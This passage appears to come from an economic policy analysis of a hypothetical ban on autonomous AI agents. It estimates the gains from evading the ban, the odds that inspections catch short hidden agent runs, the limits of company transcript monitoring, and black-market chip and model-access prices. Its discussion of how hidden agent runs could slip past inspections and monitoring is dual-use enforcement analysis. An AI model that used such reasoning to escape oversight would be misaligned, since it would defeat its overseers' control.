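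If Erdil and Barnett are right, the largest gains require AI at work in millions of offices, shops and factories. Bounded services could legally provide much of that value under a ban, and no secret operation could provide the rest. If Cotra is right, a single hidden laboratory might pull far ahead of everyone else. Sytsma's simulations somewhat support Cotra's view, since growth was fastest where agents made up at least 90 percent of researchers, but those simulated economies also had enormous amounts of compute.

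The revenue of AI companies can be used to estimate roughly what a lead in AI is worth. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. At 4.7-fold a year, one month of growth is 14 percent. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue that got one month ahead of schedule would increase its annual revenue rate by about $1.4 billion, or by $1.9 billion at 8-fold growth.

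The $1.4 billion is the value of a month's lead, and the value gap is only the part that depends on agents. If services that remain legal could provide three-quarters of the lead, agents would be responsible for about $350 million. Even this estimate is generous, because it counts all revenue growth as the result of better models, when some of it comes from more salespeople, more chips for serving customers and customers learning how to use AI. Still, it is a large sum for one company and one month, and a laboratory could sell the improved model as an ordinary, legal service.

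### The experiments that researchers still have to run

The main objection to the feedback loop is that researchers need more than ideas. They have to test them, and tests on AI models use a lot of compute. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt to describe the effect:

software progress = labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

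Labor includes the work of both people and AI. Research compute is what a company uses for experiments, as opposed to training the final model. With both at 1 for an ordinary laboratory before AI helped much, the formula gives these results:

| Labor | Research compute | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

Ten times the labor makes progress only three and a half times as fast if compute for experiments stays the same. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will therefore buy or reassign compute to match. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, but training compute is a separate budget from compute for experiments. If labor and compute for experiments both grew by the same factor, labor would account for 55 percent of the combined effect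 and compute for 45 percent. Applying labor's share to METR's 80 percent leaves 44 percent for AI's direct contribution.

Anthropic would arguably have had less reason to add the compute without AI, so that part can be credited to AI too. For a company that can buy chips openly, the distinction is partly a matter of how you count. It is decisive for an evader, who can copy the software but may be unable to add chips without attracting attention. In the last row of the table, a hidden laboratory with ten times the usual labor and a hundredth of the usual research compute would progress at less than half the speed of an ordinary laboratory without AI. It would need about 43 times the usual labor to match the ordinary laboratory, and running the agents that supply this labor also takes compute.

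Cotra accepts that experiments limit the gain, but concludes that if AI has doubled overall progress despite this limit, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. A model's capabilities depend on training compute and on discoveries that make better use of it. Training compute did not grow faster, so the discoveries must have come two to three times as fast. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, which means labor had to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Because each discovery makes the next one harder to find, Cotra raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

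Other estimates are lower. A METR researcher guessed in July 2026 that overall progress would double once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Tadepalli's formula gives the same result if research compute is held constant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a best guess that four times faster labor would make progress 1.75 times as fast. All of these estimates imply that a large increase in labor would produce a moderate increase in progress.

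The strongest evidence against a hard limit comes from METR, which saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. AI might also learn to choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. But METR studied a company with one of the world's largest supplies of compute, and its finding does not apply to someone with a few hundred hidden chips. Tadepalli concludes that regulators should restrict research compute, which would slow a secret laboratory even if nobody discovered its agents.

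### Why yearly inspections would miss most short runs

A ban that relies on catching agents while they run is seriously hard to enforce against research. Suppose an inspector makes surprise visits at equal intervals, each visit reveals everything running at that moment, and the evader starts a run at a random time. The chance of catching the run is then its length divided by the time between visits.

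| Length of run | One visit a year | One visit a month |
|---|---|---|
| 21 hours, like the enzyme search | 0.2% | 3% |
| 48 hours, like the protein design session | 0.5% | 7% |
| 88 hours, like the Navier–Stokes run | 1% | 12% |
| 6 months | 50% | 100% |

An inspector would have to visit about 100 times a year to be sure of catching an 88-hour run. With fewer visits, an evader who learned the schedule could start after one visit and finish before the next. The evader could not hide an agent that manages a supply chain or a customer's account this way, because its value depends on running all year.

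The finding itself would rarely reveal that an agent had produced it. A proof in Lean is valid whether a person, a service or an agent wrote it, and a chemist can test a molecule without knowing who designed it. In a services world, legal AI services would constantly be making discoveries, so one more would arouse no suspicion. The disputes over the 2026 discoveries show how hard it is to trace where a result came from, even when the companies answer questions. OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge its prompts, but it could not rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

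Inspectors would do better to examine records than to try to catch an agent running. If data centers had to keep tamper-proof logs of which customers used their chips and for what, inspectors who visited once a year could discover a run that had ended months earlier. The Navier–Stokes run would have stood out in such logs because it had 10,000 agents working at once. But the protein run would have appeared as 260 chips in use for two days, which is ordinary for a commercial data center. The logs would therefore have to show whether a person had set and ended each task, not just how many chips were in use.

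AI research is easier to find from outside, because a laboratory that wants the gains to compound needs a lot of compute for months. An agent run secretly inside a legal laboratory is harder to find. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, according to IT之家. The company's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people review about 50 of them. If an employee let one of those agents pursue an open-ended goal over a weekend, its work would be hidden among a vast number of permitted tasks.

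Even experts invited into a company can disagree with it about what they find. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. METR had eleven weeks, internal data and the company's cooperation. An inspector looking for a forbidden agent would have a narrower question to answer, but whoever knew the answer would be trying to hide it.

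## How much of the gap an evader could keep

Even an evader who is never caught keeps only part of the value gap, and how much depends heavily on who the evader is. The evader might be a firm using an agent in its own business, a seller renting agents to others, a lone operator running one from home, or a state using them for its economy or armed forces.

### What innovators usually keep

William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) estimated how much of the benefit from new technology American businesses kept between 1948 and 2001. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can pass the full saving on to customers through lower prices, or keep some of it as profit above the normal return on its capital. Nordhaus used productivity and profits to work out how much of the saving became extra profit, and concluded that it was a minuscule fraction. *Who Gains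 from Innovation?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version of the work, gives the figure as about 2.2 percent.

The 2.2 percent combines two estimates. Innovators keep about 7 percent of the benefit at first, and their extra profit then shrinks by around 20 percent a year as others copy them. Suppose an invention saves society $100 a year forever. The inventor gets $7 in the first year and 20 percent less each year after that. At a discount rate of 9 percent, the saving is worth about $1,100 today and the inventor's income is worth about $24, or 2.2 percent of the saving's value.

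The copying rate is a rough judgment, but the result doesn't depend much on it. If extra profits shrank by only 10 percent a year, the inventor would keep 3.3 percent, and with no copying, 7 percent. More seriously, the estimate treats all productivity growth as innovation by businesses. Some of it comes from university research, better education or workers' small improvements, which nobody could have charged for. A company with a strong patent may keep far more than the average. The estimate also leaves out gains that innovators took as salaries, and the data end before the rise of the largest internet companies.

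Nordhaus's figure is a reasonable starting point for an evader who uses a secret AI agent to make a discovery. If the discovery is worth $100 million to society, the evader might expect to keep a few million. Investors in the late 1990s seem to have expected much more. In an example in the NBER summary, the rise in technology companies' share prices made sense if the companies could keep 90 percent of the benefit they created. Would-be evaders could also overestimate their share, and some would break the ban for a gain they never received.

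The figure is a poor guide to how much a firm could keep by using an agent for everyday work. Innovators lose their extra profits largely because rivals copy them, and a ban on agents would forbid the copying. The ban would therefore work a little like a patent for a firm that broke it, and that firm's advantage would last longer if other firms complied.

### Competition, secrecy and the legal alternative

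In the earlier example of office work, a lawful service with human review costs $64 per task and an unreviewed agent costs $30. While customers still need some law-abiding firms, the market price has to cover those firms' $64 cost, so a single evader can also charge $64 and keep the $34 difference. If enough firms evade to serve every customer, they compete and the price can fall toward $30, which gives customers nearly all of the saving.

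AI could change how fast that happens. Hadfield and Koh note that AI shoppers may search more easily than people and know more about the available products, which would increase price competition. But they cite experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without an agreement between their owners, and evidence of a similar effect at German gas stations. Neither effect requires an autonomous agent, since a bounded service can compare or set prices. Both effects would change the profits of law-abiding firms as well as evaders.

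Secrecy reduces the gain further. An evader cannot advertise an illegal agent, describe it to investors or insure against its mistakes. If the evader buys a stolen model that turns out to be useless, no court will order a refund, so the evader has to deal with people it already trusts or pay in small installments. The agent's contracts may also be unenforceable, since even where agents are legal, it is unclear when their actions bind the organization that uses them. Anthropic warned investors about this in its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*).

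Large data centers are hard to hide because of their buildings, power lines and cooling. An evader also cannot sign a long public lease for computing, and short leases are expensive even for legal buyers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion in one quarter on compute under short-term commitments, at significantly higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts. The company named this spending and a $2 billion charge for matching donations as main reasons for its loss.

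The legal service remains available, so breaking the law adds only the $34 difference per task, or about $25 if the law lets services run without human review.

### A firm that charges the market price

A firm that uses an agent internally can avoid many of these deductions because only its method is secret. The financial reports or translated contracts it sells look like anyone else's, so it can advertise them, sign ordinary contracts and take customers to court. If its rivals comply with the ban, it can charge the same price as they do.

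If such a firm performs 300,000 tasks a year and the agent saves $34 on each, the firm saves $10.2 million a year. That volume is large but not extraordinary. At a machine cost of $10 per task, the firm would spend $3 million a year on AI, and Rijo reports that more than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic over $1 million in the year to September 2026.

The saving shrinks quickly if the firm has to share it or cannot find enough hidden compute. The last column of the table subtracts an invented $1 million a year for secrecy costs, such as paying extra to employees who know about the agent and disguising the equipment.

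| | Tasks a year | Kept per task | Yearly gain | After $1 million for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the whole saving | 300,000 | $34 | $10.2 million | $9.2 million |
| Half the saving goes to customers | 300,000 | $17 | $5.1 million | $4.1 million |
| Hidden compute allows a tenth of the volume | 30,000 | $34 | $1.02 million | $20,000 |
| Both | 30,000 | $17 | $510,000 | −$490,000 |

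The shortage of compute reduces an evader's profit more than the price cut does, because the cost of secrecy does not fall in proportion to the amount of work. A firm that can hide only a tenth of its work would barely break even, before counting the risk of punishment.

Whether compute would be that scarce depends on the job. At $3 per chip per hour, the whole $3 million would pay for about 114 chips running all year, or roughly 14 eight-chip servers, which might fit in a single machine room. For this kind of work, it may not be very difficult to keep a forbidden agent small enough to hide. An agent that needed ten times as much computing per task would require a room full of equipment and enough electricity to raise suspicion.

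The firm could also rent chips or model access openly and disguise the agent's work as a long series of legal briefs. The AI provider might notice, but would lose revenue if it acted. Anthropic found that customers who had broken its usage policies or commercial terms accounted for 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That comes to roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over the first nine months of 2026. These violations weren't specifically about autonomy, but they show that a provider can earn a lot from customers who break its rules.

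A firm evading the ban would find its agents' mistakes harder to disguise than its chips. If the agents complete 300,000 tasks a year at 99 percent reliability, 3,000 of the results will be bad, and no employee will see them before they leave the firm. Some will reach customers, who may ask how a reviewer could have missed them. The firm could reduce the number by paying people to check more of the work, but it broke the law to avoid that expense.

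### When law-abiding rivals come under pressure

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that firms that keep strict human oversight of AI will be at a significant disadvantage and may become uncompetitive. They expect investors to move money toward firms that hand more control to AI, because AI can work without rest and is cheap to copy. Their argument is about a market in which any firm may do this. Under a ban, law-abiding firms could also report a competitor whose prices seem impossibly low.

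An evader has a reason to keep its price at $64 a task, where it earns the most per customer and gives rivals little cause for suspicion. This puts less immediate pressure on rivals, although the evader can still use its extra profit to hire their best staff or win over their customers in other ways. If it cut its price to $47, it would keep only $17 a task and would have to double its volume to earn the same amount. It has more reason to do so if it has spare capacity.

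Once several firms have cut their prices, competition reduces evaders' profits faster than it reduces the incentive to evade. At a price of $47, a law-abiding firm with costs of $64 loses $17 on every task, or $5.1 million a year on 300,000 tasks. An evader of the same size makes $5.1 million. Switching from a legal service to an agent is therefore still worth $10.2 million a year to a firm determined to stay in business, the same as before prices fell. If the firm would otherwise close and lose nothing, evasion is worth $5.1 million. Firms that would never have broken the law for higher profits may do so to survive, even though most of the benefit is by then going to customers.

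### Selling agents to other people

A seller of agent access could collect part of the gain from many evaders. If ten firms could each gain $10.2 million a year from an agent and the seller charged each a third of that, it would take in $34 million a year. This estimate excludes smuggling chips to those firms, which would be a separate business with different prices.

But the seller loses the internal user's main advantage, because its product is itself illegal. It has to tell strangers what it offers, and any of them might be an inspector. Customers also have trouble judging the product, since someone who pays for an autonomous agent might receive an ordinary service that runs on a timer, and would have difficulty reporting the fraud to the authorities. A cautious buyer would pay little until the agent had worked for months, and a buyer with technical staff might build one from legal services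 instead.

Where agents are legal, autonomy costs very little extra. Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents provides the computing environment for long-running agents. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a private research firm, customers pay $0.08 for each active hour on top of the normal charge for using the model, or about $700 for an agent that runs continuously for a year. The price is low because it reflects what the environment costs to run and what competitors might charge for a similar one. A ban would remove the legal competitors, so an illegal seller could charge much more, up to whatever the buyer expected to gain.

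Anthropic's total revenue shows that buyers will pay large sums for AI in a legal market. According to Rijo, the company's amended filing of November 2026 reports $17.0 billion for the third quarter. Sacra puts revenue for the first nine months at $33.2 billion, of which $26.3 billion came from usage-based charges and $6.9 billion from subscriptions. This split does not separate agents from assistants or bounded services, because subscribers can use agents and customers who pay by use may only be asking a model to summarize documents.

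In February 2026, Anthropic announced that its programming agent, Claude Code, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. At that rate, it would account for about 13 percent of the company's revenue for that quarter. This is a low estimate of the share from all agents, because customers also build their own agents on Anthropic's models. But it is a high estimate for strictly autonomous agents, because programmers mostly give Claude Code a defined task and review the result, which a services world would allow.

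Anthropic earns an average of less than $75 a month from each person at a large organization who uses Claude for work other than coding, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. That is under $900 a year, a small fraction of an office worker's salary. These users may get little benefit from Claude, or they may get a great deal and pay only a small part of what it is worth. Revenue figures are not enough to tell which.

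An AI developer's revenue can be much smaller than either the user's benefit or the value gap. The firm with 300,000 tasks pays the developer $3 million a year for a legal service and saves $336 a task, or $100.8 million, compared with employing people to do everything. If it switches to an illegal agent on the same model, it saves another $10.2 million, and the developer still receives $3 million. That revenue is 3 percent of the user's benefit and less than a third of the value gap.

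Revenue can fall while customers benefit more. Sacra reports that lower prices reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, but customers could do the same work for less. Sellers also keep only part of their revenue as profit. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58 cents for each dollar of revenue, although that includes the cost of developing new models. A secret seller using a stolen model would save on development but probably pay more for everything else.

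### One person with an agent

A lone operator can keep all the profit and has few colleagues who could reveal the secret. Trading needs the fewest customers, but trading agents have shown little advantage over legal software. Freelance work is more like the office example.

Suppose the operator sells the same $64 tasks online and each review takes an hour. With a legal service, one person working full time could review about 2,000 tasks a year. The agent removes that limit, and the operator might sell 4,000 a year without looking too unusual. If the operator's time is worth the $50 an hour a reviewer would cost, the operator gains $34 per task by using an agent, or $136,000 a year. This is a lot of money for one person, though it is a little over 1 percent of the large firm's gain.

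An operator with few assets may also avoid paying for mistakes. The agent's cost of $30 per task includes $20 for expected losses. If the operator can close an account and reopen under another name whenever a customer complains, customers bear that $20 instead, and the operator's yearly gain rises to $216,000. Marketplaces can make this harder by checking identities, and new accounts usually have to charge less until they have good reviews.

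A lone operator who grew much larger would be easier to find. At 30,000 tasks a year, one person would appear to be completing 120 every working day. To avoid notice, the operator would have to spread the work over false accounts, recruit accomplices or register a company, and would then face the same costs of secrecy as other firms. There may therefore be many lone operators, but each will probably stay small unless the agent finds something that can be sold once for a large sum.

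### Why a state counts the gain differently

A state could keep more of the value gap than a firm could, because most of what a firm loses to customers and domestic rivals stays within the country. If agents added 1 percent to the output of a country that produces $1 trillion a year, the gain would be $10 billion. The firms running the agents might keep only a few percent of it, as Nordhaus's estimate suggests, but the rest would still make the country richer. If taxes took 30 percent of the gain, even officials who cared only about the budget would have $3 billion in extra revenue. The state would lose only the part that went abroad, through cheaper exports or foreigners copying its discoveries.

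A state that evades the ban also keeps the full value of any military advantage. If an agent improves an air defense system, for example, the armed forces have no customers who can demand lower prices. The state's gains in security or influence may come directly at a rival's expense. The advantage is greatest while rivals obey the ban, and it shrinks if they secretly develop their own agents. A government that suspects them of doing so may evade the ban just to keep up.

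States can hide military and research agents more easily than firms can. They have classified budgets, guarded sites and staff used to keeping secrets, and their own police are unlikely to investigate. But a state could not grow its economy by putting agents to work in thousands of businesses without other countries noticing, so to collect most of the $10 billion it would have to break the agreement openly or leave it. A state that cheated while staying in the agreement would get mainly the military, intelligence and research benefits.

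Ordinary fines would not reduce these gains. If a government fined its own defense ministry, the money would only move from one public account to another. A court that ordered the program closed would depend on the same government to carry out the order. Other countries can refuse to sell chips to the offender, restrict trade or threaten retaliation. These measures can do serious harm, but other governments have to choose to use them, and they may need the offender as a customer or an ally.

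A country's leaders may also want different things than its people do. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state has little incentive to represent its citizens if it gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits and no longer needs their labor. Agents could therefore give leaders more power at home, which the leaders would count as a gain, even when most citizens would be better off without the agents.

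A state bears more of the damage from an unreviewed agent than a firm does. An agent that disrupts a power grid may cost its owner very little and the country billions. A government that takes such risks seriously has a reason to comply that a private evader lacks, although it may disregard damage in other countries.

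## What black-market prices for chips and model access show

An evader who cannot get enough computing power legally has to buy it from someone willing to break the law, who will want a share of the private gain. No country bans autonomous agents, so the hidden compute to run one has no market price yet. The closest evidence comes from China, where traders now ask several times the American price for Nvidia's most powerful AI chips. The United States has restricted exports of those chips to China since 2022.

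### The parts of a black-market price

The price of a smuggled server covers its legal cost and a payment for the smuggler's risk. Anything buyers pay beyond that, because there are too few servers for everyone who wants one, is a scarcity rent. A smuggler breaks even when

price = (C + T + q × F) / (1 − q)

where C is the legal cost, T is the cost of transport and middlemen, q is the chance that the authorities catch the shipment, and F is what the smuggler would pay to avoid the punishment. Dividing by 1 − q makes the servers that get through pay for those that don't.

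Someone who knows only a server's black-market price cannot tell how much of it is payment for the smuggler's risk and how much is scarcity rent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a server costs $550,000 legally and $50,000 to move, that the authorities catch one shipment in five, and that the punishment is as bad as losing $1 million. The break-even price is then $1 million, of which $400,000 is payment for risk. If the server sells for $3 million, the other $2 million is scarcity rent. But if the authorities caught three shipments in five, the break-even price would be $3 million and there would be no scarcity rent.

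A high price that compensates smugglers for risk lasts as long as the risk does. If the high price instead reflects rent, that profit attracts more smugglers, and their competition brings the price back toward break-even unless something limits how many servers they can obtain.

A seller can charge no more than the buyer's private gain, and supply determines how close the price comes to that limit. Suppose five buyers would gain $5 million, $4 million, $3 million, $2 million and $1 million from a server. If three servers reach the market, the price settles between $2 million and $3 million, because a fourth buyer would start bidding below that range and only two would buy above it. The buyer with the most to gain still comes out at least $2 million ahead. If smugglers could bring in any number of servers, the price would fall to their break-even price of $1 million, however much the buyers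 stood to gain. The price is therefore a lower limit on what actual buyers expect to gain, and a low price may only mean that many servers are getting past the ban.

In 2024, Chinese data centers charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. The A100 was under export controls, but China evidently had enough of them that renters paid no premium.

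Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found more than 70 competing chip distributors in July 2024. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China, roughly a third of the country's total, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Premiums remained moderate despite the ban. In July 2025 a server with eight B200 chips cost 3 million to 3.5 million yuan, about 50 percent above the standard price, according to DIGITIMES. Epoch AI also lists reported deals, including one in which a trader sold chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price for $103 million and another in which chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million.

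### How the price of a B300 server rose

The B300 is one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, and a standard server holds eight of them. A Reuters report from April 2026, carried by The Standard as *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, puts the price of a server in China at about 4 million yuan in late 2025 and 7 million by April. By June, Chinese chip traders were telling the *Financial Times* that it had passed 8 million, according to Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. The price rose most steeply after that, reaching $2.8 million in early November according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, and up to $3.4 million later that month according to Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.

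| | Price in China | Price in the United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $590,000 | $500,000 | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | $1 million | $550,000 | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | $1.1 million | $400,000 to $550,000 | 2.0 to 2.8 |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | about $550,000 | 5.1 |
| Late November 2026 | up to $3.4 million | about $550,000 to $650,000 | 5.2 to 6.2 |

Sources disagree on the American price. OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market*, which summarizes the *Financial Times* report, puts it at about $400,000, below the $550,000 that Reuters' sources gave two months earlier. The American price has probably risen since. Ford and King (2026), in *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*, report that some of Nvidia's biggest customers learned in August of server price increases. A 15 percent increase would raise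 the $550,000 figure to about $630,000, but the American price explains very little of the rise in China's black-market price.

The November figures are also less trustworthy than the earlier ones. They are sellers' quotes for unverified hardware, and may be higher than any buyer paid. Some B300s do seem to reach China. Liu reports in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of them, enough for four servers, through monitoring systems linked to China Telecom's network. This finding doesn't show what anyone paid for them.

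In March 2026 US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and accused Liaw and two others of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to Chinese buyers. Liaw pleaded not guilty. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) traces the spring price surge to this arrest, after which other brokers and middlemen saw that the risk had grown and far fewer servers got through. One prosecution can therefore raise both the payment for risk and the scarcity rent.

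Demand was growing at the same time. According to The Standard, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen, all Chinese AI providers, each reported that use of their models in February and March was up to six or seven times its December level. Both governments had approved Nvidia's H200 chip for export to China, but it had still not shipped because they disagreed about the conditions. Prices would probably have risen even if enforcement had stayed the same.

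Prices for older chips give a better idea of how much of the black-market markup comes from scarcity. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that five-year-old A100 servers in China rose from about 200,000 yuan to as much as 600,000. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, so reselling a server that crossed the border years ago carries little legal risk. Nearly all of the extra 400,000 yuan for such a server must be scarcity rent.

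The shortage also spread to smaller hardware. Nvidia's RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card that start-ups use to run language models, rose from around 50,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to as much as 130,000, according to Thubron. Buyers who could not get a B300 apparently bid up the price of substitutes. If a ban on agents restricted only the newest chips, evaders could still buy these substitutes at a higher price.

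### One chip, two markets

Until recently, a Chinese company could also rent export-controlled chips in a data center abroad, without smuggling them. In early November, Downing reported, Nvidia was imposing a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese business on overseas partners that rent out its chips. The US government then went further with a rule on remote access, which it announced on November 16 and which took effect three days later.

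Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, explains that almost any AI data center in the world now needs a US license to serve companies headquartered in China, because the threshold for requiring one is so low. Shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil also requires a license unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

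Data centers that had planned to serve Chinese customers were left with spare chips. Stan's *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (2026) reports, citing CNBC interviews, that sellers offered thousands of B300s. Others tried to rent their spare capacity to US customers. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) cites an index showing that the hourly rent for one B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24. Over roughly the same weeks, the quoted price of a server in China rose from $2.8 million to as much as $3.4 million.

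The same chip became cheaper outside China and more expensive inside it, so the gap between the two prices depends heavily on how hard it is to get a chip across the border. The rule is not the only cause, because the Chinese price had already reached $2.8 million a week before the announcement. Rents had also started to fall in October, a co-founder of the company that publishes the rental index told Bloomberg, according to The Business Times. There is no general glut, since new orders for B300s take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026).

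A price gap of this size tempts people who own chips legally. Someone who buys a server for $600,000 and sells it to a smuggler for half the Chinese price makes $900,000. In a services world, legal data centers would hold enormous numbers of chips, and their owners would be similarly tempted if evaders were desperate enough. Tracking the chips would make diversion riskier but also raise the value of each diverted chip.

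### What the price implies for each hour of use

A server's price is easier to compare with an agent's earnings when it is expressed per hour. Eight chips running continuously for four years provide 280,320 chip-hours, so a smuggled server at $3 million costs about $10.70 per chip-hour, and an American buyer's server at $550,000 costs about $1.96. Buying the smuggled server is better than having none only if the buyer expects each chip-hour to be worth at least $10.70, roughly $8.70 more than an American buyer needs.

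The true threshold is higher because the buyer pays upfront and earns the money back over years. The smuggled server may also stop working, and Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. The second row of the table adds a 10 percent discount rate, and the third row also adds a 10 percent chance each year of losing the server to a breakdown or seizure. In both rows, each year's earnings are counted at the end of the year.

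| Required value per chip-hour | Server at $3 million | Server at $550,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full use for four years | $10.70 | $1.96 |
| With discounting | $13.50 | $2.48 |
| With discounting and a risk of loss for the smuggled server | $17.24 | $2.48 |

If the server sits idle half the time, all these figures double. Electricity matters much less, adding about 18 cents per chip-hour for a server that draws 14 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

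Buyers may well expect to earn that much, because computing power is also expensive where it is legal. At a rent of $7.19 per chip-hour, a B300 server outside China would bring in $2.0 million over four years of full use, though it costs only about $550,000 to buy. Buyers wait months for new servers, so those who already have them can charge more than the list price would suggest. Part of the $8.70 therefore comes from a worldwide shortage that is unrelated to the export ban. The smuggled server costs only about $3.50 more per chip-hour than renting legally.

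Even that figure is uncertain. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports a different index, which put the B300 at $10.85 an hour on November 28. At that rate, a legally owned server would bring in $3.04 million over four years, about what a smuggled one costs. But rent also has to cover the building, electricity and staff, so comparing it with a purchase price understates how much the ban adds to the price.

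Chinese rents provide another check, at least for the spring. In April, the highest reported rent for a B300 server was 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, or roughly $4.70 per chip-hour. At that rent, an owner would recover the April purchase price of 7 million yuan in a little over three years, so it looks like a price a sensible business might pay. A buyer who paid $3 million would need rent of about $14 per chip-hour to recover the money as quickly.

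### What an agent's owner could afford to pay

These prices reflect the value of compute, not of autonomy. China does not ban agents, and a B300 server can run a chatbot, a translation service or an agent equally well and costs the same whichever its buyer wants to run. Still, some of the demand for chips surely comes from agents, since The Standard reports that Morgan Stanley attributes the rapid growth of Chinese models partly to their better coding and agentic abilities.

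If AI services were legal but autonomous agents were banned, an evader might pay no premium for chips, because a firm could buy them openly for its legal services and secretly use some to run an agent. A premium would appear only if governments tracked chips so closely that the evader needed unrecorded ones. The price difference between recorded and unrecorded chips would then be much closer to a price for forbidden use, but no such market exists today.

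The office example shows roughly how large a premium an evader could bear. The reviewed legal service costs $64 per task and the agent costs $30, including $10 for the machine, so the agent saves $34. The machine cost could rise to $44, or 4.4 times the legal level, before that saving disappeared. At five to six times the legal level, as in China in November, the machine would cost $50 to $60 per task and the agent $70 to $80, which is more than the legal service. If chips account for only half the machine cost and the rest stays the same, the agent would cost $50 to $55 and save $9 to $14 per task. A firm with 300,000 tasks a year would then save $2.7 million to $4.2 million, before the cost of secrecy and the risk of punishment.

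A premium like China's would therefore make evasion unattractive for much ordinary office work even if nobody caught the agent, but it would do very little to stop a short research run. At six times the legal price, the computing for Anthropic's protein design session would cost at most $225,000 instead of $37,500. Someone who expects to keep a few million dollars from a discovery would pay that.

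The comparison with China also omits the legal risk to a buyer evading the ban. Reselling the chips is legal in China, so most of the legal risk falls on the people who smuggle them out of the United States and its trading partners. Many Chinese technology companies still avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books for fear of American sanctions. Under a worldwide ban on agents, the buyer would also be breaking the law, and the expected punishment would lower the maximum price it would pay. The black-market price could then be lower than the evader's gain suggests, even if very few chips were for sale.

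### Why access to a model can cost less than the legal price

An agent also needs access to a model, which, unlike chips, sells at a discount on the black market. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but resellers there sell access for as little as a tenth of the official price, according to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. They can charge so little because some of what they sell is stolen, some is a weaker model under Claude's name, and some draws on subsidized access that Anthropic offers to other customers.

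The discount is smaller than it seems when the customer gets a worse product. Qian cites an audit by researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, who tested 17 resellers of various models. At least one sold a model labeled as Google's Gemini 2.5 that scored 37 percent on a medical test, compared with 84 percent for the real one. Resellers can also read everything that passes through their systems, and Chinese developers allege that some sell these records. A programmer might accept that risk for a low price, but it would seriously endanger someone hiding an illegal agent.

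The chip and model markets differ because only one buyer can own a given chip, while a model can be copied at almost no cost. When the authorities seize a server, there is one fewer to sell, and the price of the rest goes up. A thief can sell many copies of a stolen model, and every buyer can do the same, so competition drives the price toward zero unless the holders keep the model to themselves. A single seller might charge a great deal for the first copy of an excellent model, but the price would soon fall once several people had it.

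A buyer of resold access to Claude still depends on Anthropic, which pays for the computers Claude runs on and can close the account. Access that might end on any day would not suit an agent meant to manage a business for a year very well. An evader with a copy of the model would no longer depend on the company but would have to provide the chips. Even if the model were stolen and passed on for free, it could need millions of dollars' worth of hidden servers to do a large firm's work.

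## How much enforcement a given gain requires

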